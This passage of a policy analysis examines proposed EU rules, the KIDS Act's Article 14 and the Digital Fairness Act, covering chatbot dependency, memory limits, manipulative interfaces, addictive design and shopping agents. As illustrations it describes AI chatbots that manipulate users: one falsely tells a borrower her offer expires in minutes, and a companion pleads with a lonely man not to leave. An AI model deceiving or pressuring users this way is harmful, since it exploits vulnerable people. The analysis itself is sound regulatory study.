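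Both proposals still need the agreement of Parliament and the Council to become law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), neither institution had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act when the post was published. Organisations were still sending the Commission comments on the KIDS Act in early December. The Digital Fairness Act would apply twelve months after it enters into force. If it took 23 months to go from proposal to entry into force, as the DSA did, it would apply from October 2029.

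### What the KIDS Act would require of chatbots

The full name of the proposed KIDS Act is "EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy" (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). It would cover social media, video apps, games, chatbots and companions, and its best-known part is a set of age limits for social media. According to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026), children under 13 could not have accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could use only "mini accounts" that run through a parent's account and stop after an hour a day. The fifteen-year-old with the video app would be just old enough for her own account, so the one-hour limit would not cut short her ninety minutes.

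The Commission's proposal would stop an eleven-year-old from opening a social media account, but it sets no such age limit for chatbots. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) questions whether this fits the way children use chatbots. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 970 French minors aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40 percent said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26 percent. Among the children of that age who used generative AI, 14 percent said they confided in it.

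Parliament may try to change this. Its November 2025 resolution called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament, 2025). OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, by contrast, asks for EU-wide youth-safety rules for AI "without limiting access to beneficial tools".

In place of an age limit, Article 14 of the KIDS Act regulates how companies design chatbots that minors can use. The fullest account of it is by Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* The article would impose these duties:

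- Providers must avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, the chatbot may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- Providers must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Micro and small enterprises do not have to do the monitoring.
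- A social network, video app or game may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and must make it easy to opt out.

The last duty would affect Snapchat, which places My AI at the top of the user's chat list.

Article 14 applies the same duties to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots", so authorities would not have to establish whether a teenager uses ChatGPT as a tutor or a friend. It would also give ChatGPT a specific duty to protect minors, which it lacks under the DSA because it is a search engine. Authorities could act against a design for its likely effects, without having to prove, as under Article 5 of the AI Act, that it distorted a decision or caused significant harm.

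Roeingh reads Article 14 as banning only the design choices that can turn companionship into dependency, not companionship itself. The text is narrower than Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen's statement at the launch that chatbots would no longer be able to play the role of "human friends" to minors, reported in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

### Where attachment becomes dependency

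Roeingh doubts that a provider can tell where that happens. He imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, promises always to be there and encourages her to come back and talk when she feels misunderstood. No single message is harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot and withdraw from other people. Yet comfort also makes a companion useful to a lonely teenager, and a warm, agreeable chatbot can feel like a friend without ever claiming to be one. Age complicates this further, since a design that has little effect on a seventeen-year-old may captivate a child of ten.

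The difficulty is greatest in the middle of the range. Roeingh lists behaviour closer to the far end, such as a chatbot that acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. A company can count such replies before release, and the audit of farewells by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that it can avoid many of them. An authority could start with these replies and address ordinary warmth later.

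However, Article 14 is about the effect on the child, which can't be measured by counting the chatbot's replies. A company could remove every clingy farewell and still have thousands of child users who talk to nobody else. Only the monitoring after release would reveal that, and small companies would be exempt from this monitoring. Under the EU's usual definition, a company with forty employees and €8 million in turnover is small, however many children use its app. An exemption based on the number of young users would fit the risk better.

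The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes Article 14 but asks for clear definitions and independent verification. Independent verification matters at least as much as clear definitions. If the law leaves "emotional dependencies" vague and lets each company assess its own product, the company will in practice decide what the term means.

### The two sides of memory

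The limit on memory addresses one of the main causes of attachment. Roeingh cites recital 32 of the proposal, which justifies the limit on the grounds that, over time, memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

Memory can also protect a child. If she mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks on Tuesday how many tablets are in a packet, a chatbot with no memory of Monday's conversation may answer her. The safety exception is meant for such cases. But a company cannot know in advance which conversations will matter for safety, so it would have to screen all of them to decide which to keep.

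One solution would be to store safety notes separately from conversations. A filter would scan each conversation and write a short note if it found signs of danger. The next time, the chatbot would receive the note but nothing else from earlier conversations.

The filter will miss some disclosures and flag some children wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 children use the chatbot and 100 of them disclose suicidal thoughts. The filter catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 children, which is 198. The company then holds 288 notes, more than two thirds of them about children who disclosed no suicidal thoughts, and has no note about ten children who did. If the company makes the filter more sensitive, it will miss fewer children but wrongly flag more. The proposal permits what is "necessary" for safety, and somebody will have to decide which error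 is worse.

The rule would also hinder harmless uses. Because general chatbots have the same duties as companions, an assistant that helps a pupil with algebra all term would by default keep no memory of what she found difficult the day before. And if a child keeps one chat open for six months, a company could argue that it is a single conversation, with no earlier one for the rule to cover.

### Behaviour that comes from training

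Training can make a chatbot clingy even if nobody gave it a clingy persona. Roeingh objects that Article 14 does not expressly address training as a source of this risk.

For a company that trains its own model, the gap is probably small. Article 14 covers "system behaviours" as well as design features, so the provider is responsible for behaviour that induces dependency, whatever produced it. If the behaviour comes from training, the provider has to retrain the model or block the replies. A rule about behaviour is arguably better than one about training methods, which would be out of date within a year or two.

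The objection is stronger for a company that builds a companion chatbot on somebody else's model. Such a company can rewrite the instructions and filter the output, but it usually cannot undo a tendency to flatter that the model acquired in training. The model's maker could, but its duties under Article 55 of the AI Act cover only large-scale risks from the most capable models. Lawmakers could help by requiring the maker to tell its customers how the model behaves in long emotional conversations, without regulating training.

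### What consumer law already forbids

The KIDS Act protects only minors. For adults, the Commission proposes the Digital Fairness Act, which mostly reworks the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. That directive covers what companies do to consumers before, during and after a sale, and it forbids unfair practices at three levels of generality.

The most specific level is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority only has to show that the company did what the list describes. One listed practice is falsely claiming that an offer is available for a very limited time in order to rush the customer. The chatbot did this when it told Marta, the indebted borrower, that her loan offer expired in ten minutes. That lie is enough under the directive, whereas the AI Act requires a material distortion and significant harm.

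The next level covers misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is misleading if it gives false information, or hides important information, in a way likely to change the average consumer's decision. It is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without threats.

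Everything else falls under the general clause. It forbids conduct that is contrary to professional diligence (the care and honesty people can reasonably expect of a trader) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour.

The man who lives alone has an arguable case at the second level when his companion chatbot begs him to stay. The blacklist does not mention chatbots, but it bans two rather similar sales tactics: telling customers that the seller's job or livelihood is in danger if they don't buy, and refusing to leave a customer's home when asked. Both rely on people's reluctance to be unkind or rude, as the chatbot's plea does.

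In February 2025, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Bamberg applied these rules to a website that promoted ticket insurance during the ordering process, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). The site framed the choice to favour the insurance, asked again after customers had declined and gave the rejection button a misleading label. The court held that this combination broke both Article 25 of the DSA and German unfair competition law, which implements the directive. Highlighting the offer in colour was not enough by itself to break these laws.

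The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the directive. The Act's explanatory memorandum cites an evaluation of consumer law, which found that the directive is still necessary but that it is unclear how it applies to new practices. Lawmakers wrote the directive in 2005, before companies competed for attention and personal data. Each member state has also put it into its own national law, so there are 27 versions.

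The stronger reason is that the Commission wants to investigate some cases itself, and it can only enforce law that applies directly, which a directive does not. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the real purpose of the change. The proposal would carry the substance of all three levels into a regulation and add a chapter on digital practices. Any breach of that chapter would automatically count as unfair.

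### A ban on manipulative interfaces for every trader

Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the DSA. Article 10 differs mainly in who must comply and what it leaves out.

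| | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Article 25 of the DSA | Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All traders | Online platforms, except small ones | All traders with an online interface |
| What it leaves out | Practices that are not commercial | Practices that the directive or the GDPR covers | Practices that are not commercial |
| Blacklisted dark patterns | A few, such as false time limits | None | Ten, and the Commission could add more |
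| Maximum fine | At least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned, in coordinated cross-border cases | 6 percent of worldwide turnover | 6 percent of worldwide turnover, if the Commission enforces it |

The proposal would therefore remove the exclusion that takes most commercial manipulation out of Article 25. It would also cover services that Article 25 does not, including Replika, which is not an online platform, and ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated only as a search engine. The chatbot run by Marta's lender would be covered even if it followed a fixed script, because Article 10 applies whether or not the software is AI.

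Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the blacklist would grow to 62 items, ten of them dark patterns. The ten include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option look like the only one. The Commission could extend the list through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It could, for example, add chatbot replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

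Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in shops and on doorsteps. But the EU treaties let lawmakers delegate only the non-essential parts of a law, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute about whether an outright ban is essential. A wider power would make that dispute harder for the Commission to win.

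Sibony and colleagues also object that the act's name is misleading, because it would govern all dealings between traders and consumers, offline as well as online. They suggest "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" instead. The official title does mention "the offline and digital single market", but a shopkeeper who hears only the name "Digital Fairness Act" may not realise that it would replace the rules for her shop.

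More important for chatbots, the proposal would turn two points from the Commission's non-binding guidance into law. Sibony and colleagues point out that Article 3(3) would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A company could then no longer argue that spending an evening scrolling, or another half hour with a companion chatbot, involves no decision that consumer law protects.

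Article 5(3) of the proposal also extends the directive's grounds for vulnerability to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues take this to mean that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. That is a clear improvement on Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, whose closed list, in the Commission's view, excludes loneliness. But the words "of such gravity" set a threshold that a man who has been mildly lonely for years might not meet, though a man whose wife died last month probably would.

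In a policy brief, the DSA Observatory (2026) went further, recommending that the general clause state that exploiting "digital asymmetry" or "digital vulnerability" breaches professional diligence. These terms reflect the idea that anyone can be vulnerable online, because the company controls the interface, knows the user's habits and can keep testing what works. Under such a rule, the man would have to prove only that the company had exploited its advantage, not that he was unusually weak. But almost every online business has that advantage, so the dispute would be about what counts as "exploiting" it.

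### Advertising and prices

Article 12 would forbid advertisements that target consumers through profiling if the profile uses sensitive data, such as health data, or if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. The DSA already has similar rules for online platforms, and Article 12 would extend them to other traders. The rules would then apply to advertisements in ChatGPT if matching an advertisement to a conversation counts as profiling.

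Article 12 would not help Marta when a loan offer appears beneath her question about a bounced payment, because debt is not sensitive data under the GDPR. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article does not contain one.

Article 13 is more useful to her. It forbids traders to set prices by profiling if this will probably harm a customer they have good reason to believe is vulnerable. A lender that reads her bank statements and charges her 30 percent interest because she looks desperate would find that hard to defend, and the harm would not have to be "significant". A lender that never looks at its customers' circumstances is safer, because the article does not require traders to collect data to find out who is vulnerable.

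### Addictive design as a legal category

The European Parliament called for a law against addictive design in December 2023. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use that term in their operative provisions. The DSA does not use it, so to challenge TikTok's infinite scroll, the Commission had to argue that the company had done a poor job of assessing and reducing a systemic risk. That argument works only against very large services. Under a law that names addictive design, an authority could challenge the feature itself, whatever the size of the app.

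The Digital Fairness Act defines addictive features as those that lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would let consumers turn these features off and ban loot boxes (paid random rewards in games) for minors.

An off switch suits autoplay and infinite scroll, which an app can work without, better than it suits a companion chatbot's simulated affection. That affection can be an addictive feature under the same definition if it leads people to use the companion compulsively or excessively, but it is spread through every reply and is also what customers pay for. The users who most need to switch it off may also be the least willing to do so. A company could instead offer a cooler tone, a reminder after an hour or neutral farewells, but somebody would have to decide which of these is enough.

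Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the digital rights association EDRi, makes a similar objection in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She credits the Commission with years of serious work and cites its estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year (about €30 per person in the EU), including the value of lost time. But she argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

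The importance of defaults supports her view. Suppose ten million adults use a video app and one in twenty ever changes a setting. Letting users turn autoplay off would protect 500,000 people, while having it off by default would protect 9.5 million. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) adds that some of the act's limits would apply only to minors, and that one of its rules could become the new cookie banner.

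The Commission can reply in part that Article 10 does not depend on users doing anything, and that Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the digital fairness rules. A company that hid the off switch behind six menus, or turned autoplay back on after each update, would probably breach Article 29. Adults may also reasonably want an absorbing feed, and giving them a choice respects that wish, while a ban would not. These are good reasons to let adults turn such features on, but weaker reasons to have them on by default, since someone who wants autoplay can turn it on as easily as someone who doesn't can turn it off.

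Patrick Grady, head of European technology policy at the think tank ITIF, objects to the category of addictive features (ITIF, 2026). He says social media addiction "is not a recognized disorder" and cannot be diagnosed, and that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He also considers the definition circular. If a feature is addictive because it leads to "excessive" use, then gripping novels and television series might be addictive too.

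Grady is right that social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis. The objection is weaker for games, because the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder. It is also weaker in consumer law than in medicine. The false deadline in Marta's case causes no disease, but it is illegal because it interferes with her decision. A law against addictive design can be justified in the same way, and it might have attracted less criticism under a less clinical name.

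The charge of circularity is harder to answer, but it doesn't apply equally to both words in the definition. "Compulsive" can be tested if it means that people carry on after deciding to stop. De Freitas and colleagues found something like this in people who kept chatting with a companion chatbot while repeating that they wanted to leave. A platform could similarly count how often users override a time limit they set for themselves.

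"Excessive" has no such baseline, and unless the proposal specifies one, authorities will disagree about whether two hours a day is too much. A cliffhanger in a novel or television series does resemble the chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say. But a novelist writes one chapter ending for all readers, while an app can learn which ending works on each user and show it when they are about to leave.

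### AI agents that buy things

Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Fairness Act deal with AI agents that make contracts for consumers. The definition covers software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention, so it would not cover a companion chatbot that only talks. Dolejš reports that the definition is independent of the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so it could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

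The first time someone uses an agent, they would have to choose among three levels of independence:

- The user confirms every contract.
- The user confirms only some contracts, according to criteria such as a maximum price.
- The agent makes contracts without confirmation.

A user might let the agent reorder groceries for up to €60 and insist on approving everything else. The trader offering the agent would have to confirm this choice in a form the user can keep, and the user could change that choice at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to give the price and the seller's identity.

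The legal scholar Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, calls these articles the most innovative part of the proposal. They include an information duty to prevent "double agents", which appear to serve the user while serving somebody else. The risk is real, but information may not be enough. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people still chose a sponsored book after the researchers had disclosed the chatbot's promotion. The choice of independence levels may help more in expensive purchases, because it makes people stop before they pay, but it would not show them the cheaper product that the agent left out.

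### The man with the companion

Today the AI Act is unlikely to help the man whose companion chatbot sends messages begging him not to go to bed, because he cannot show significant harm. The DSA barely applies to standalone companion chatbots.

The KIDS Act could unintentionally help adult users. Article 14 applies to chatbots that minors can use, so a company that cannot keep minors out might remove the clingy replies for everyone. But the company could also introduce reliable age checks and run two versions, in which case adults who proved their age would still get the clingy replies.

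The Digital Fairness Act would give him a much better case. The app sells subscriptions, so its efforts to keep him talking are commercial practices. Staying in the conversation would be a transactional decision under Article 3(3). The authority would then have to show that the interface is likely to manipulate consumers, and could use tests of the companion's farewells as evidence. It would not need to show that he had lost sleep or become ill.

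The company's best argument would be that a sentence in a conversation is not part of an "interface", which suggests buttons and menus. That argument should probably fail, because the DSA defines an online interface as any software, and Article 10 would also cover how a trader operates the interface. Lawmakers could settle the matter by mentioning conversational replies in the text.

Even if he won, the companion would only have to stop pleading. It could still be kind, available all night and better company than anyone he knows. If he then gave up seeing other people, Article 10 would give him little protection, because nobody would have deceived or pressured him. The rule on addictive design might still apply, but an authority would have to show that his use was compulsive or excessive, and he may say that he is simply happier. The act covers only commercial practices, so it would not apply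 to a free companion with no commercial purpose.

### The adult with the endless feed

Suppose the fifteen-year-old is now eighteen and still opens the video app to watch one clip. The KIDS Act would no longer protect her. Under the Digital Fairness Act, she could switch off autoplay and infinite scroll, and the company could not obstruct her. If she did, the app would stop after each clip and she would have to decide whether to watch another, a choice the design had removed.

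The switch would have less effect on what she watches. If three years of recommendations have given her a taste for dieting videos, the next clip will still be about dieting when she presses play. That would change only if the recommender itself counts as an addictive feature, as the Commission argued in its DSA case against TikTok. But switching off a recommender means replacing it with another ranking, and very large platforms already have to offer one that does not use profiling.

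People who use smaller apps would see the biggest change. The DSA's risk rules do not cover a video app with ten million EU users, but the Digital Fairness Act would apply to it in full, because a company's size would affect only the penalty.

The Commission might still be unable to act against such an app, because it could investigate and fine companies only for "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". The current regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities defines these as infringements that harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states, together accounting for at least two thirds of the EU's population. If the new version keeps this threshold, national authorities would remain responsible for an app that is popular in only five countries. For a companion start-up with €2 million in revenue, even the Commission's maximum fine of 6 percent of revenue would be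 €120,000, less than the €140,000 it already risks under the AI Act.
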